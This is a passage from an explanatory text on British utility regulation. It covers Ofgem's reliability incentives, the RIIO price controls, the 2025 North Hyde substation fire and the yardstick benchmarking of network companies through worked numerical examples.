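penalty = 0.14 × (interruptions − 71.6) + 0.21 × (minutes − 67.7)

If it recorded 75.6 interruptions and 77.7 minutes, it would lose £0.56 million for the four extra interruptions and £2.1 million for the ten extra minutes, or £2.66 million in total.

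If Eastern's annual revenue were a hypothetical £300 million, its penalty for minutes could not exceed £3.75 million, which it would reach at about 18 minutes over its target. Any further delay that year would cost it nothing under the scheme. The limit protects companies from ruin, but it also weakens their incentive to reduce delays in a bad year.

In the first version, the only reward for reliability was a single payment of up to 2% of revenue for a company that beat both targets in 2004/05. To earn all of it, the company had to reduce interruptions by 15% and minutes lost by 20%, measured from its 2001/02 performance or from the final target, whichever was easier. If Eastern started from its targets and beat them by 7.5% for interruptions and 10% for minutes lost, it would earn half the maximum, or £3 million.

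From 2005, companies could gain revenue as well as lose it every year. Jamasb and Pollitt report that Ofgem raised the revenue at stake, in either direction, to 1.8% for minutes lost and 1.2% for interruptions. If the earlier rates had also applied to rewards, Eastern would have earned about £2.2 million for a year with the same improvement.

### Whether the payments were large enough

Jamasb, Orea and Pollitt estimated that the improvements made between 1995 and 2003 gave customers only about 20% of the benefit they could have had (*Estimating the marginal cost of quality improvements*, 2012). An earlier version of the study put the share at 30% (*Estimating Marginal Cost of Quality Improvements*, 2010). Either figure implies that reliability was too low even though it had not declined.

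The study covered 12 of the 14 British companies. It estimated the cost of preventing power cuts by comparing each company's total spending with the minutes of supply its customers lost the following year, allowing for network size and weather. It used the following year's figure because money spent on prevention reduces power cuts later. Within a single year, a storm both causes power cuts and raises repair costs, which can make it look as though spending more leads to worse service.

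The working paper gives these average values for one minute without power for one customer. The last value is converted from the paper's figure of £0.18 million per company.

| | Value per minute |
|---|---|
| What customers would pay to avoid it | £1.92 |
| What it costs the company to prevent it | 25.6p |
| What the scheme paid in 2004/05 | about 8p |

Preventing another lost minute was therefore worth far more than it cost, but the payment covered only about a third of the cost. The researchers calculated that the best level of reliability would have required cutting lost minutes by 45.5%, while the companies had cut them by 9.1%. Customers gained £43 million per company out of a possible £144 million, which gives the 30% estimate.

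The estimate mainly reflects the rules before the scheme, which was in force for only the last of the eight years. The value of £1.92 comes from a 2004 survey of households and businesses, and preliminary results from a 2008 survey suggested that it was too high. Even at half that value, the best level would still have required 29% fewer lost minutes. Errors in the companies' records are harder to allow for, because they were as large as 30%, while the measured improvement was only 9.1%.

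The gap between 8p and 25.6p also makes the incentive look weaker than it was, because customers eventually repaid part of what a company invested. They repaid less of any increase in running costs, so companies had less incentive to hire extra repair crews than to invest. Jamasb and colleagues found that companies with poor reliability would improve mainly by spending on running costs, so the scheme may have had the least effect where service was worst.

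### Results after 2002

The early results were mixed. Jamasb and Pollitt show that interruptions rose at the start of the 2000–2005 price control and fell towards its end, while minutes lost generally fell. Several companies introduced new recording systems in 2001/02, just before the scheme began, so comparisons with earlier years are unreliable. By the late 2010s, however, British customers lost power roughly half as often as in the early 2000s, and for roughly half as long, excluding exceptional events.

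The scheme probably contributed, since it made automatic switches and faster repairs more profitable. But nobody can say how much of the improvement it caused. Ofgem applied it to every company at once, again leaving no comparison group. Ofgem also raised the companies' allowance for capital spending, excluding money specifically for quality, from £3.9 billion in 2000–2005 to £5.6 billion in 2005–2010. Some of the new equipment would have improved reliability without any incentive payment.

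The figures also show little about the condition of the network. If an automatic switch restores power within three minutes, they exclude the interruption, even though the cable has failed. Ofgem recognised in 2000 that companies might improve their short-term results by replacing less equipment. It planned to track the failure rates of different types of equipment and ask companies to explain any adverse trend, but it set no target for failure rates because it feared that a target would encourage unnecessary spending.

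### Targets that were too easy

An easier target lets a company earn more for doing what it would have done anyway. If Eastern's target were ten minutes too high, the company would gain £2.1 million a year at the 2004/05 rate, or £16.8 million over an eight-year price control.

British Gas Trading made a complaint of this kind when Ofgem set the price control for 2015 to 2023, the first for electricity distribution under a broader system called RIIO. It appealed against the new licence terms of ten companies, arguing in part that their targets for interruptions and customer satisfaction were too lenient. The Competition and Markets Authority decided the appeal in *British Gas Trading Limited v The Gas and Electricity Markets Authority* (2015).

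British Gas lost its challenge to the targets. The Competition and Markets Authority ordered a change on only one of the five grounds, which concerned a separate incentive for companies to forecast their spending accurately. This is weak evidence that the targets were demanding, because the authority had to decide whether Ofgem had made an error, and a regulator can set a fairly generous target without making one. The dispute also shows that targets are hard to correct once a price control has begun. British Gas had to make a formal appeal, which was decided almost eight months after Ofgem's decision and six months into the new control.

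### Storms that do not count

Weather can change a company's figures far more than good management does, so Ofgem allowed companies to ask for exceptional events to be removed from their figures. Under the 2001 rules, a company had to give notice within a week and later persuade the auditors, who considered how many customers the event had affected, how predictable it was, and how well the company had responded. Ofgem gave the fuel crisis of 2000 as an example of an unpredictable event. It refused to exclude events merely because they were far from the historical average.

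Without such a rule, the scheme would reward and punish companies for luck. But an exclusion removes the payment for restoring power quickly when customers may need it most. At 8p a minute, a company would normally lose about £800 for leaving one home without power for a week, but it avoids that penalty if the event is excluded.

Compensation to customers replaced part of it. Under the 2005 rules that Jamasb and Pollitt describe, a company had 24 or 48 hours to restore power after severe weather, depending on the category of storm, and longer after the worst storms. If it missed the deadline, it owed £25 to each customer who claimed, plus £25 for every further 12 hours, up to £200. With a 48-hour limit, payments to a customer stopped rising after five and a half days without power. The rules also capped a company's total storm compensation at 2% of revenue.

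Storm Arwen exposed this weakness in November 2021. It cut off more than a million customers, mostly in northern England and Scotland, and nearly 4,000 homes had no power for over a week. The maximum compensation had risen to £700 by then. After the storm, the companies agreed to pay more than that to the customers who had waited longest, but this was too late to influence how many spare crews and generators they had ready. Because the scheme excludes exceptional storms, a company could still earn a reward for reliability in a year when some of its customers had no power for a week.

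## Widening the scheme to many outputs: Britain's RIIO system and its innovation funds

The interruptions scheme put a price on reliability, but most of an electricity network's work still had no price. Between 2008 and 2010 Ofgem reviewed the RPI−X system and replaced it with RIIO, which stands for "revenue = incentives + innovation + outputs". Outputs are results that the regulator specifies and funds, and under RIIO they ranged from customer satisfaction to the condition of transformers.

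### Why Ofgem replaced RPI−X

Ofgem credited RPI−X with lower costs and better reliability, but the networks now had to connect wind farms and prepare for electric cars and heat pumps. Ofgem expected this to need about £32 billion of investment by 2020, roughly double the earlier rate. RPI−X was good at cutting the cost of a network that stayed much the same, but it gave companies little reason to try new methods whose benefits would arrive after the next review. It also still rewarded them for replacing repairs with investment.

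RIIO differed less from RPI−X than its new name suggests. RPI−X had by then become much more than a simple price cap, as Joskow points out, and RIIO kept its price review, asset base and allowed return. The first RIIO controls lasted eight years instead of five, starting in April 2013 for gas networks and the high-voltage electricity grid and in April 2015 for local electricity distribution.

### Six kinds of output

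Ofgem's *Strategy decision for the RIIO-ED1 electricity distribution price control* (2013) set out six categories of output for the local networks. The consequences of good or bad performance differed greatly between categories.

| Category | Example | Consequence for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Fewer and shorter power cuts | Reward or penalty |
| Customer satisfaction | Survey scores | Reward or penalty |
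| Connections | Average time to connect a small customer | Reward |
| Social obligations | Finding and helping vulnerable customers | Reward |
| Environment | Carbon footprint | Published figures only |
| Safety | Obeying safety law | Enforcement by the safety regulator |

Ofgem set no financial incentive for safety and left it to the Health and Safety Executive, which can prosecute a company that breaks the law. Rewarding companies for having few accidents would have been hard anyway, since serious accidents are rare and a company could improve its figures for minor ones by recording fewer of them.

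Ofgem also saw a danger in paying only for results within the control period, because a company could meet every target for eight years while its equipment wore out. It therefore added "secondary deliverables", indicators of future performance such as asset health. Each company proposed a target for the condition of its equipment and had to justify it by comparing costs and benefits.

The current version, the Network Asset Risk Metric, puts a money value on the risk of failure:

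annual risk = probability of failure in a year × cost of a failure

Suppose an old transformer has a 2% chance of failing this year and a failure would cost £5 million, so the risk is £100,000. A new transformer with a 0.2% chance of failure would reduce the risk to £10,000, so the replacement counts as £90,000 of risk removed. Replacing a transformer with a 0.5% chance of failure would remove only £15,000, even if the new equipment cost the same. This metric gives a company a reason to start with the most dangerous transformers, whereas a company that had promised to replace a certain number could have picked the easiest ones. But the probabilities are estimates, and few transformers fail in any one control period, so Ofgem has little direct evidence to check them against.

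### Treating all spending alike

RIIO also dealt with the bias towards investment. Ofgem combined opex and capex into one total, totex, and fixed in advance the percentage that would enter the asset base. At 70%, a company that spends £1 million on either switches or repair crews adds £700,000 to its asset base and recovers £300,000 from customers straight away, so it no longer gains by choosing one over the other.

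The company then shares with customers any difference between its actual totex and its allowance. In the first electricity distribution control, the companies' share ranged from 53% to 70%.

The incentive is weaker for a lasting saving because the saving passes to customers at the next review. At a discount rate of 7%, a company that keeps half of a permanent saving for eight years keeps 21% of its value, compared with 14% over five years. The longer price control was partly meant to offset this weaker incentive.

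Totex can still leave a company with a reason to build too much. If the allowed return exceeds the cost of capital, the company gains from a larger asset base, and it can get one by persuading the regulator to approve a larger plan. The allowance then covers the extra spending, so the company bears no overrun on it.

### A menu that rewards honest forecasts

Every company therefore has a reason to forecast high costs. Ofgem responded with the information quality incentive, which it developed from the menu it had first used in 2004. The company's forecast helped determine its allowance, its share of any difference between the allowance and actual spending, and a bonus or deduction. In setting the allowance, Ofgem gave its own estimate three times the weight of the company's forecast.

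In the following invented menu, Ofgem thinks the work should cost 100. The last three columns show the company's overall gain or loss for three possible levels of actual cost.

| Company's forecast | Allowance | Company's share | Bonus | Cost is 100 | Cost is 110 | Cost is 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | +2 | **+2** | −3 | −8 |
| 110 | 102.5 | 40% | +0.5 | +1.5 | **−2.5** | −6.5 |
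| 120 | 105 | 30% | −1.5 | 0 | −3 | **−6** |

Each figure comes from

gain = bonus + share × (allowance − actual cost)

A company that expects to spend 110 and forecasts 110 gets a bonus of 0.5 but bears 40% of a 7.5 overrun, so it loses 2.5. If it forecasts 120, the larger allowance is worth less to it than the bonus it gives up, and it loses 3. If it forecasts 100, it gets the best bonus but bears half of a large overrun, and also loses 3. The bold figures, where forecast and cost agree, are the best in their columns. The company still gains from cutting costs afterwards, because it keeps 30% to 50% of every pound it saves.

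The menu works only if the company's forecast does not influence Ofgem's own estimate. Suppose the company forecasts 120, and this leads Ofgem to raise its estimate to 105 and shift the whole menu up by 5. If the company expects to spend 110, it now loses only about 0.9, so it has gained by exaggerating. The reward for honesty is also small. In this menu, a company that exaggerates by 10 gives up just 0.5, while a slightly higher estimate from Ofgem could be worth several times as much.

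British Gas Trading won its 2015 appeal on only one ground, which concerned this incentive. Ofgem dropped the incentive from the second round of controls. Ofgem now rewards or penalises companies for the quality of their business plans. In the second round, it also gave companies a smaller share of savings where it had less confidence in the cost forecasts.

### Separate money for innovation

The "innovation" in RIIO's name refers to funds outside the normal allowance. Suppose a new way of monitoring cables costs £2 million to develop and takes four years. From the fifth year it saves £500,000 a year for ever. At a discount rate of 7%, the savings are worth £5.4 million today, so the project is well worth doing. Under a five-year cap, the company keeps only the fifth year's saving, worth £0.36 million, and refuses. An eight-year control lets it keep four years of savings, worth £1.3 million,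 which is still less than the development cost. Sharing costs and savings equally with customers does not help, because it halves both the company's cost and its savings.

Other companies can also copy a successful method without paying for the failures that came before it. A regulator may want them to, because every network's customers benefit, but copying further reduces what the inventor can expect to earn.

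Ofgem's first large response, the Low Carbon Networks Fund, came before RIIO. It offered electricity distributors up to £500 million between 2010 and 2015, partly through small allowances and partly through an annual competition. Customers paid for most of each project, and in return the companies had to publish what they learned. RIIO continued both methods. The Network Innovation Allowance gave each company a small percentage of its revenue for minor projects, and the Network Innovation Competition funded large trials. The electricity competition offered up to £90 million a year, which Ofgem cut to £70 million after a review in 2017. The Strategic Innovation Fund replaced the competition in 2021 and had £450 million to spend over five years. Ofgem runs it with the government agency Innovate UK, and projects must pass a feasibility stage and a testing stage before applying for the largest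 grants.

The consultants Pöyry and Ricardo evaluated the first of these funds for Ofgem in 2016. They estimated that projects costing roughly £250 million would produce net benefits of £1.1 billion to £1.7 billion under the companies' existing plans, and several times as much if every network adopted the successful methods. These figures were forecasts and relied heavily on the companies' own plans. The gap between the two estimates suggests that funding research is not enough, because once a trial ends, a company adopts the method only if the ordinary price control makes it profitable.

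### Whether companies earned too much

The strongest criticism of the first RIIO controls was that they were too generous. In 2017 the consumer charity Citizens Advice estimated that gas and electricity networks would make £7.5 billion in unjustified profit over eight years. It blamed Ofgem for overestimating interest rates, the networks' business risk and the prices of materials and labour. Small errors in these estimates matter because the asset base is large. If shareholders fund £4 billion of a £10 billion asset base, an allowed return on equity one percentage point too high costs customers £40 million a year.

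In 2020, the National Audit Office reached a similar conclusion about electricity networks alone. It found that the companies had provided good service, but that customers had paid at least £800 million more than necessary because Ofgem had set some targets too low and allowed too much for the cost of capital.

The companies' trade body, the Energy Networks Association, disputed the charge, arguing that the networks had become cheaper and more reliable since privatisation and that investors needed a fair return to finance the work ahead. High profits alone do not show that the targets were too easy, because an efficient company with a hard target can report the same result as an ordinary company with an easy one. But nearly all the networks earned more than Ofgem had assumed, and if the targets had been about right, more of them should have earned less. The eight-year controls made matters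 worse because Ofgem's mistakes stayed in place for three years longer than before.

The second round, RIIO-2, began in 2021 for gas and transmission and in 2023 for electricity distribution. Ofgem went back to five-year controls and reduced the companies' share of savings, to about a third for National Grid's transmission business. It required companies to return money for specified projects they did not complete. It also introduced a form of earnings sharing. Customers receive part of any return more than three percentage points above the expected level and bear part of any shortfall of more than three points.

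Allowed returns fell too. In the first round, National Grid's transmission business was allowed a return on equity of 7% above RPI inflation. For the second, Ofgem wanted to set the return a quarter of a point below its own estimate of the cost of equity, because companies usually beat their targets. The Competition and Markets Authority overturned that deduction in 2021, which left the return at 4.55% above CPIH, a measure of inflation that is usually lower than RPI. Ofgem therefore had to correct easy targets by setting harder ones, rather than by cutting returns on the assumption that companies would beat them.

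### The position in late 2026

The third round began in April 2026 for gas and transmission and runs until 2031. Ofgem approved an initial £28 billion, of which £17.8 billion is for maintaining gas networks and £10.3 billion is for electricity transmission, according to Vox Markets' *Ofgem approves £28bn package for energy transmission networks*. Ofgem expects that by 2031 total investment will reach £90 billion and add about £108 a year to a typical household's gas and electricity bills. National Grid reported an allowed return on equity of 6.12% above inflation, up from 4.55%. Part of the rise reflects higher interest rates, so it does not by itself show that returns are again as generous as in the first round.

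Electricity distribution remains under RIIO-2 until March 2028. The five groups that own most of the local networks have published plans to spend £47.3 billion over the following five years, according to *UK distribution networks publish GBP 47.3 billion five-year plans* (2026). Enerdata's *National Grid proposes a EUR14bn investment in the UK power distribution grid* (2026) puts National Grid's share at £12 billion, about 50% more than in the current period. SSE, which owns networks in northern Scotland and southern England, wants £8.7 billion, plus about £1.5 billion that would depend on later events. Its plan includes rebuilding or burying about 350 kilometres of high-risk overhead line.

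These are requests, and a company gains if Ofgem approves more than the company turns out to need. Ofgem expects to publish a draft decision in summer 2027 and a final one at the end of that year. Ofgem has far more staff for such work than most American state commissions, which Joskow gives as one reason plans like RIIO have spread slowly in the United States.

### The fire at North Hyde

On the night of 20 March 2025, a transformer caught fire at North Hyde, a National Grid substation in west London. The fire cut power to 71,655 customers, including Heathrow, Europe's largest airport, which closed. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances supply and demand on the British grid, investigated the incident for the government and Ofgem.

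NESO's *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) traced the fire to a bushing, an insulated connection that carries high-voltage current into the transformer. Moisture had most likely entered it and caused a short circuit, which set fire to the oil inside. National Grid had sampled the bushing's oil in July 2018 and found moisture in its most serious category. Under its own guidance, such a reading indicated "an imminent fault and that the bushing should be replaced". Staff recorded the reading, but nobody replaced the bushing or took the transformer out of service.

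Later maintenance might have given the company another chance to notice. National Grid scheduled basic maintenance on the transformer for October 2021 but gave priority to riskier work elsewhere. A fault on the neighbouring transformer prevented it in October 2022, and a defect at another substation prevented it in September 2024. The company then rescheduled it for May 2025 and later moved it to November. In the meantime, it inspected the transformer every three months with heat cameras and radio-frequency equipment. These surveys could not detect moisture, though they might have picked up its effects, and the last ones, in December 2024, showed nothing of concern.

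The substation also had little protection once the fire started. Two of its three transformers, both dating from 1968, stood close together with no fire barrier between them. National Grid had installed a fire suppression system instead, but a 2022 review found that it did not work, and it was still out of service in July 2024. The fire disabled the second transformer after 28 minutes. The third, 30 metres away, was undamaged but lost power because it shared a circuit with the second. National Grid maintains that a working suppression system would not have prevented the fire from starting.

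The usual indicators gave no warning. National Grid scored the transformer at 12.7 on a scale where 100 means the end of its working life, but the score excluded bushings because they are replaceable. NESO also reports that 87% of the company's transformers were within their normal maintenance schedule in May 2025, which met its 85% target even though 108 were overdue. Ofgem had allowed £18.65 million for advanced monitoring, but National Grid decided that North Hyde did not meet its criteria for installing it.

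The fire illustrates the limits of regulating by outputs. A measure of asset health that covers the transformer but not the bushing gives a company no reward for replacing the bushing, and a company can meet a target for the average while its most important job is overdue. The fire does not establish that RIIO caused the delay or the fire itself. NESO did not find that National Grid had put off the work to save money, and under RIIO-2 the company would have kept only about a third of any saving. The reasons the company gave were mostly about when it could safely switch equipment off.

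Airlines and passengers also bore much of the harm, but National Grid's revenue formula did not count their losses. Heathrow could have reduced these losses. It had three separate supply points, but it needed 10 to 12 hours to reconnect its systems if one failed, and it had judged such a failure unlikely. BBC's *Heathrow considering legal action against National Grid over fire* reports that the airport was considering legal action and said National Grid "could and should" have prevented the fire.

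### Enforcement after the fire

Ofgem (2025) described the cause as preventable and opened an investigation on 2 July 2025, the day NESO published its final report. *Investigation into National Grid Electricity Transmission plc and its compliance with obligations* covers the company's legal duty to maintain an efficient, coordinated and economical transmission system, and a licence condition that requires it to have enough resources to run that system properly. Neither mentions bushings or sets a maintenance interval, so Ofgem has to show that what happened at North Hyde fell short of a general standard.

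The engineering firm DNV audited a selection of National Grid's substations. In *Independent Asset Audit on critical National Grid Electricity Transmission (NGET) substation assets* (2026), Ofgem welcomed DNV's conclusion that the company generally followed good practice and calculated its end-of-life scores correctly. The accuracy of the scores is limited reassurance, because a correct score did not help at North Hyde. Ofgem also requested improvements in five areas, including deferred maintenance and the testing of oil in bushings, and asked why the company had postponed so many oil samples. National Grid (2026) promised new procedures for these two areas by the end of April 2026 and a comparison of its maintenance targets with the rest of the industry's by the end of December.

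On 11 March 2026, the day of that reply, National Grid also agreed to pay £20 million into a fund for energy consumers over failures at a different substation, Harker in Cumbria (Ofgem, 2026). The North Hyde case was still open then, and Ofgem had announced no decision by early December 2026, more than 20 months after the fire.

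## Setting targets by comparing firms, and what to do when there are few

Ofgem can compare National Grid's maintenance with that of only two other onshore transmission companies in Britain, both in Scotland. For local distribution it had 14 companies, which is enough for a regulator to use the costs of some to judge what the others need to spend. Economists call this yardstick competition, because firms that don't share customers still compete on cost.

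### Paying each firm what the others cost

Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed setting each firm's price from the costs of identical firms. In its simplest form, with n firms,

price for firm i = total cost per household of all the other firms / (n − 1)

Suppose a regulator sets each of four water companies' prices at the average cost of the other three, and each company spends £100 per household. All four then receive £100. If one cuts its cost to £88, it still receives £100 and keeps the whole £12, so its incentive power is 100%. The other three now receive only £96 and must find savings of their own or lose £4 per household. Once all four have cut their costs to £88, every price is £88 and customers receive the entire saving. A permanent price cap gives the same incentive but leaves the savings with the firm. The regulator must leave each firm's own cost out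 of the average, because otherwise the first company's £12 saving would lower its own price by £3.

The scheme works less well with fewer firms. In each row below, one firm's cost changes while the others still spend £100.

| The one firm's cost | Price for each other firm, if there are four | Price for the other firm, if there are two |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | £100 | £100 |
| £88 | £96 | £88 |
| £130 | £110 | £130 |

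A flood or mountainous terrain might explain the £130 cost. With four firms, each of the others gains £10 a household without doing anything, and with two, the other firm gains £30. The unlucky firm receives £100 and loses £30 in either case, so the regulator must adjust for its circumstances or risk bankrupting it.

Firms can also agree not to compete. Suppose that cutting costs by £12 takes effort worth £4. A firm that does this alone gains £8, but if every firm does it, every price falls by £12 and each firm is £4 worse off than if none had cut costs. Two firms can agree not to cut costs more easily than 14 can, and each would soon notice if the other broke the agreement, because its own price would fall by the full £12.

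Firms with the same owner don't even need an agreement. If one company owns k of the n firms and they are all the same size, a saving at one lowers the prices of its sister firms, and

incentive power = 1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1)

An owner of two firms out of four keeps 67% of a saving, while an owner of both firms in a two-firm industry keeps nothing, as under full cost recovery. Jamasb and Pollitt report that mergers had left Britain's 14 distribution networks with seven owners by 2007. An owner of two of the 14 would still keep 92%. The regulator could restore the full incentive by leaving sister firms out of each other's averages, but it would then have fewer firms to compare.

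### Regression with a shifted line

Real firms are not identical, but Shleifer's scheme also covers firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe. In practice, regulators try to estimate how much those differences should affect each firm's costs.

Ofgem used a method called corrected ordinary least squares, or COLS. It first fitted a line relating companies' operating costs to their size, then moved the line down until it touched the company with the lowest cost for its size. For example, the fitted line might be

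cost in £ million = 10 + 0.5 × size

A company of size 100 should then spend £60 million. If it spends £54 million, and no other company is further below the line, Ofgem lowers the whole line by £6 million. A company of size 80 that spends £55 million then has an efficient cost of £44 million, and its score is 44/55, or 80%. In the 1999 price review, according to Giannakis and colleagues, Ofgem required inefficient companies to close three-quarters of the gap by 2001/02. This company's gap is £11 million, so it would have had to save £8.25 million.

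How efficient a company looks depends on how the regulator measures its size. Yu, Jamasb and Pollitt (2007), in *Incorporating the Price of Quality in Efficiency Analysis*, report that Ofgem at first gave customer numbers a weight of 50%, and network length and energy delivered 25% each. At the next review it swapped the weights of customer numbers and network length, which would have made companies with long rural lines look more efficient.

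Moving the line also makes every company's target depend on one company's accounts. If the cheapest company in the example had left out £4 million of costs, the other company's efficient cost would really be £48 million, not £44 million. At the 2004 review, Ofgem tried other versions of the regression, including one that treated the 14 companies as nine ownership groups. It then gave each company the benefit of the doubt by using the higher of its score from the main regression and its average score from the alternatives.

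Ofgem's main regression covered only operating costs, so a company could improve its score by recording repairs as investment. Giannakis and colleagues, using a different method, found that Southern's average efficiency was 91% on operating costs but 82% on total costs, while Northern's was 62% and 76%. A regulator looking only at operating costs would have been too lenient with Southern and too hard on Northern.

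### Data envelopment analysis

Norway, which had about 180 distribution companies, used data envelopment analysis (DEA). For each company, DEA searches for the cheapest combination of other companies that would do at least as much work, rather than fitting a line.

| Company | Customers | Kilometres of line | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100,000 | 5,000 | £12 million |
| Y | 150,000 | 4,000 | £10 million |
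| Z | 50,000 | 6,000 | £8 million |

Half of Y plus half of Z would serve 100,000 customers over 5,000 kilometres for £9 million. X spends £12 million on the same work, so its score is 75%. In general, the score is the smallest θ for which some set of weights λ satisfies

Σ λⱼ × (output of company j) ≥ output of company i, for every output

Σ λⱼ × (cost of company j) ≤ θ × (cost of company i)

The advantage is that the regulator can point to real companies that do the job for less. But a company unlike any other scores 100% by default, and this happens more often when the regulator measures more things. When Giannakis and colleagues added two measures of reliability to a model of British companies' total costs, the number scoring 90% or more rose from three to nine out of 14. They also found that SWALEC, a small company in South Wales, scored 60% against companies of any size but 79% against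 those of similar size. Choosing between these comparisons is hard with 14 companies and much easier with 180.

The choice of benchmarking method can change a firm's efficiency score. A benchmarking report for CEER, an association of European energy regulators, found that average scores from data envelopment analysis (DEA) were considerably lower than those from corrected ordinary least squares (COLS). If a regulator turns scores directly into price cuts, as Norway did, the choice of method affects firms' revenue.

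Norway also did more than other countries to allow for terrain and weather. From 2007 its regulator counted snow, forest and coastal climate as part of the work a company does, and then adjusted the scores for such things as the number of islands served. *Efficiency Effects of Quality of Service and Environmental Factors* (Growitsch, Jamasb and Wetzel, 2010) tested the importance of such conditions with data on 128 Norwegian companies from 2001 to 2004. It condensed 95 measures of geography and weather into seven factors, some of which affected performance in the standard models. These effects vanished in a model that attributed every lasting difference between companies to circumstances, and average efficiency was much higher. But if a company had been badly run for all four years, that model would also attribute its poor performance to circumstances. The data cannot show how much of a lasting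 difference is due to management.

### What comparison does to quality

In its plain form, the yardstick is dangerous for quality. If one of the four water companies saves £3 a household by neglecting its pipes, it keeps the £3, and each of the other three has to cut its price by £1. Those three then have less money to maintain their own pipes, so they are under pressure to neglect them too. Under an ordinary price cap, one firm's neglect does not reduce another firm's revenue.

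The effect on safety spending depends on whether every firm has to do the work. If a new safety rule costs each company £5 a household, every company's price rises by £5 because the average cost of the other companies has risen by that amount. If one company does the same work voluntarily, its price does not change and it bears the whole £5. A regulator that doesn't recognise the benefit will also score that company as less efficient.

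However, in the model in *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition* (Tangerås, 2002), regional monopolies should spend more on quality under a well-designed yardstick scheme than when a regulator deals with each one separately. A regulator that deals with firms separately must leave efficient firms some excess profit, or they will pretend to be inefficient. Asking for more quality raises that excess profit, so the regulator asks for less than it otherwise would. Comparing firms makes it harder for them to pretend, so the regulator can ask for more quality without adding as much to their excess profit.

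The result depends on the regulator having an informative measure of quality and paying firms for quality. It therefore supports combining yardstick competition with a quality incentive, rather than relying on average costs alone. Even then, *Yardstick Competition and Quality* (Tangerås, 2009) finds, in a later model with two firms, that spending on quality can rise or fall when yardstick competition begins.

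The largest real example is American hospital care, where the public insurance programme Medicare has since 1983 paid hospitals a flat rate for each admission, based on the national average cost of treating that type of illness. Tangerås reports that Medicare patients' average stay fell by a quarter between 1980 and 1985, and cites a 1991 survey that found little direct evidence of worse care. That finding is only partly reassuring for electricity or water, because hospitals, unlike network companies, can win customers from one another by offering better care.

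### Putting quality into the benchmark

The British data show why a regulator should not judge companies on cost alone. Giannakis and colleagues scored the 14 electricity distributors from 1991/92 to 1998/99 and found that cost-efficient companies were not necessarily reliable. The correlation between total-cost and reliability scores was only 0.28. London scored 70% on cost and 100% on reliability, while MEB, in the Midlands, scored 85% and 53%.

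These figures don't show that saving money causes power cuts, because if it did, the correlation should be negative. London's cables are mostly underground, where they cost more to install but are safe from storms, which could explain both of its scores. Companies whose efficiency improved also tended to improve their reliability.

Giannakis and colleagues preferred a model that counts interruptions as an input, like money, which a good company uses sparingly. But London scored 100% in this combined model because it was already the best on reliability, however much it spent. The remedy is to put a price on interruptions:

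benchmarked cost = company's spending + cost of power cuts to customers

A regulator can compare companies by adding the cost of power cuts to customers to each company's spending. If one company spends £50 million and its power cuts cost customers £10 million, its total is £60 million. Another that spends £45 million but whose power cuts cost customers £20 million has a total of £65 million. Comparing spending alone would rank the second company first. Norway adopted this combined measure in 2001, using estimates of what customers would pay to avoid losing power.

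The price put on a lost minute then matters a great deal. Yu and colleagues calculate from a British survey that power cuts in 2003/04 cost customers about £2.8 billion, three and a half times the distributors' operating costs of £801 million. With values that high, a small error in the price could outweigh a large difference in efficiency. Ofgem doubted the survey because its values were so high.

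Researchers also disagree about which companies look more efficient when quality is included. Growitsch, Jamasb and Pollitt (2005), in *Quality of Service, Efficiency and Scale in Network Industries*, studied about 500 electricity distributors in seven European countries and found that small ones looked less efficient once quality was counted. They cite a study by Ajodhia and colleagues of 44 companies in four countries that found the opposite.

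### The value of a water company

When two sizeable English water companies plan to merge, the competition authority considers whether having one fewer company to compare would make it harder for the regulator, Ofwat, to judge the rest. After an inquiry of this kind, the government blocked rival bids for South West Water from Severn Trent and Wessex Water in 1996.

A small change in the target can cost customers more than a merger saves. Suppose the four cheapest companies spend £95, £100, £104 and £107 per household each year, and Ofwat bases everyone's allowance on the third cheapest. If the cheapest company merges with another and stops reporting separate accounts, the allowance rises from £104 to £107. Across 25 million households, the extra £3 comes to £75 million a year.

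Ofwat estimates efficient costs with regressions that account for factors such as the number of properties, the length of mains, the difficulty of treating the water, and population density. In the 2019 price review, it based its targets on the fourth most efficient of 17 companies for water and the third most efficient of ten for wastewater. Four companies disputed its decisions. In 2021 the Competition and Markets Authority kept the general approach but chose a slightly easier benchmark, partly because of the models' limits. Anglian Water argued that the models did not cover the extra cost of keeping its leakage unusually low, and the authority allowed it more money. The same problem arose with London's electricity, because an allowance based on average costs covers only average quality. Five companies also disputed the 2024 review.

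The industry had already raised a more general objection in 2005. According to Oxera's *Yardstick competition*, the trade body Water UK argued that there were no more "easy wins" and that future savings would be much smaller. Companies have an obvious interest in saying so, but comparisons do become less reliable as companies' costs converge. If true costs differ by 20% and the model is out by 5%, most of the measured gap is real, but once the worst companies have caught up and true costs differ by only 5%, much of the gap may be error.

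### When there are only two or three firms

A regulator with too few firms to compare can instead compare each firm with a hypothetical network. In an engineering or "norm" model, engineers design a network to serve the firm's customers where they are and estimate its cost. Spain and several Latin American countries have used such models. Sweden began using them in 2003, although it had plenty of real companies to compare. *The effects of average norm model regulation* examined 138 Swedish network areas between 2000 and 2007 and found that the models did not represent real networks adequately, and that companies that outperformed their models tended to behave opportunistically. Using a model avoids the risk of collusion between the firms being compared, but companies can dispute every assumption in it.

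A regulator with few domestic firms can compare them with foreign ones, which are real companies and less likely to collude with a domestic firm. New South Wales had only six electricity distributors, so a 1999 study for its regulator added companies from Britain, New Zealand and elsewhere in Australia. But wages, accounting rules and legal standards differ between countries, which makes comparison harder. Growitsch and colleagues cite a comparison of 63 distributors in six European countries in which the companies' ranking was fairly stable across methods but their scores were not. Such a comparison can show that a monopoly performs worse than a Dutch one, but it is less useful for deciding how much to cut the monopoly's prices.

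Regulators can also compare divisions within a firm. In 2003 Kennedy and Smith compared the zones of Britain's rail network, which had a single owner. The zones shared accounting rules and technical standards, so their data were easier to compare than foreign data. The divisions have to do the same job, because a repair team's costs are of little use in judging a call centre's. The firm also decides how to divide shared costs between them, and a wasteful head-office policy affects every division equally. The comparison also creates little competition, since one owner receives all the profits.

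The remaining option is to base the target on the firm's own past record, which is always available. From 2005 Ofgem paid distributors 4.8p for each kilowatt-hour by which they reduced energy losses below a target based on their own record over the previous ten years. A company that cut its losses by 10 million kilowatt-hours a year would gain £480,000 a year, and Ofgem let it keep the benefit for five years. The targets ranged from 4.96% to 8.73% of the energy distributed. They differed partly because of geography, but a company that had neglected its losses for ten years also got an easier target than one that had reduced them early. If companies expect the regulator to use the same method again, they have a reason not to improve too quickly.

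## Funding required safety work outside the price cap

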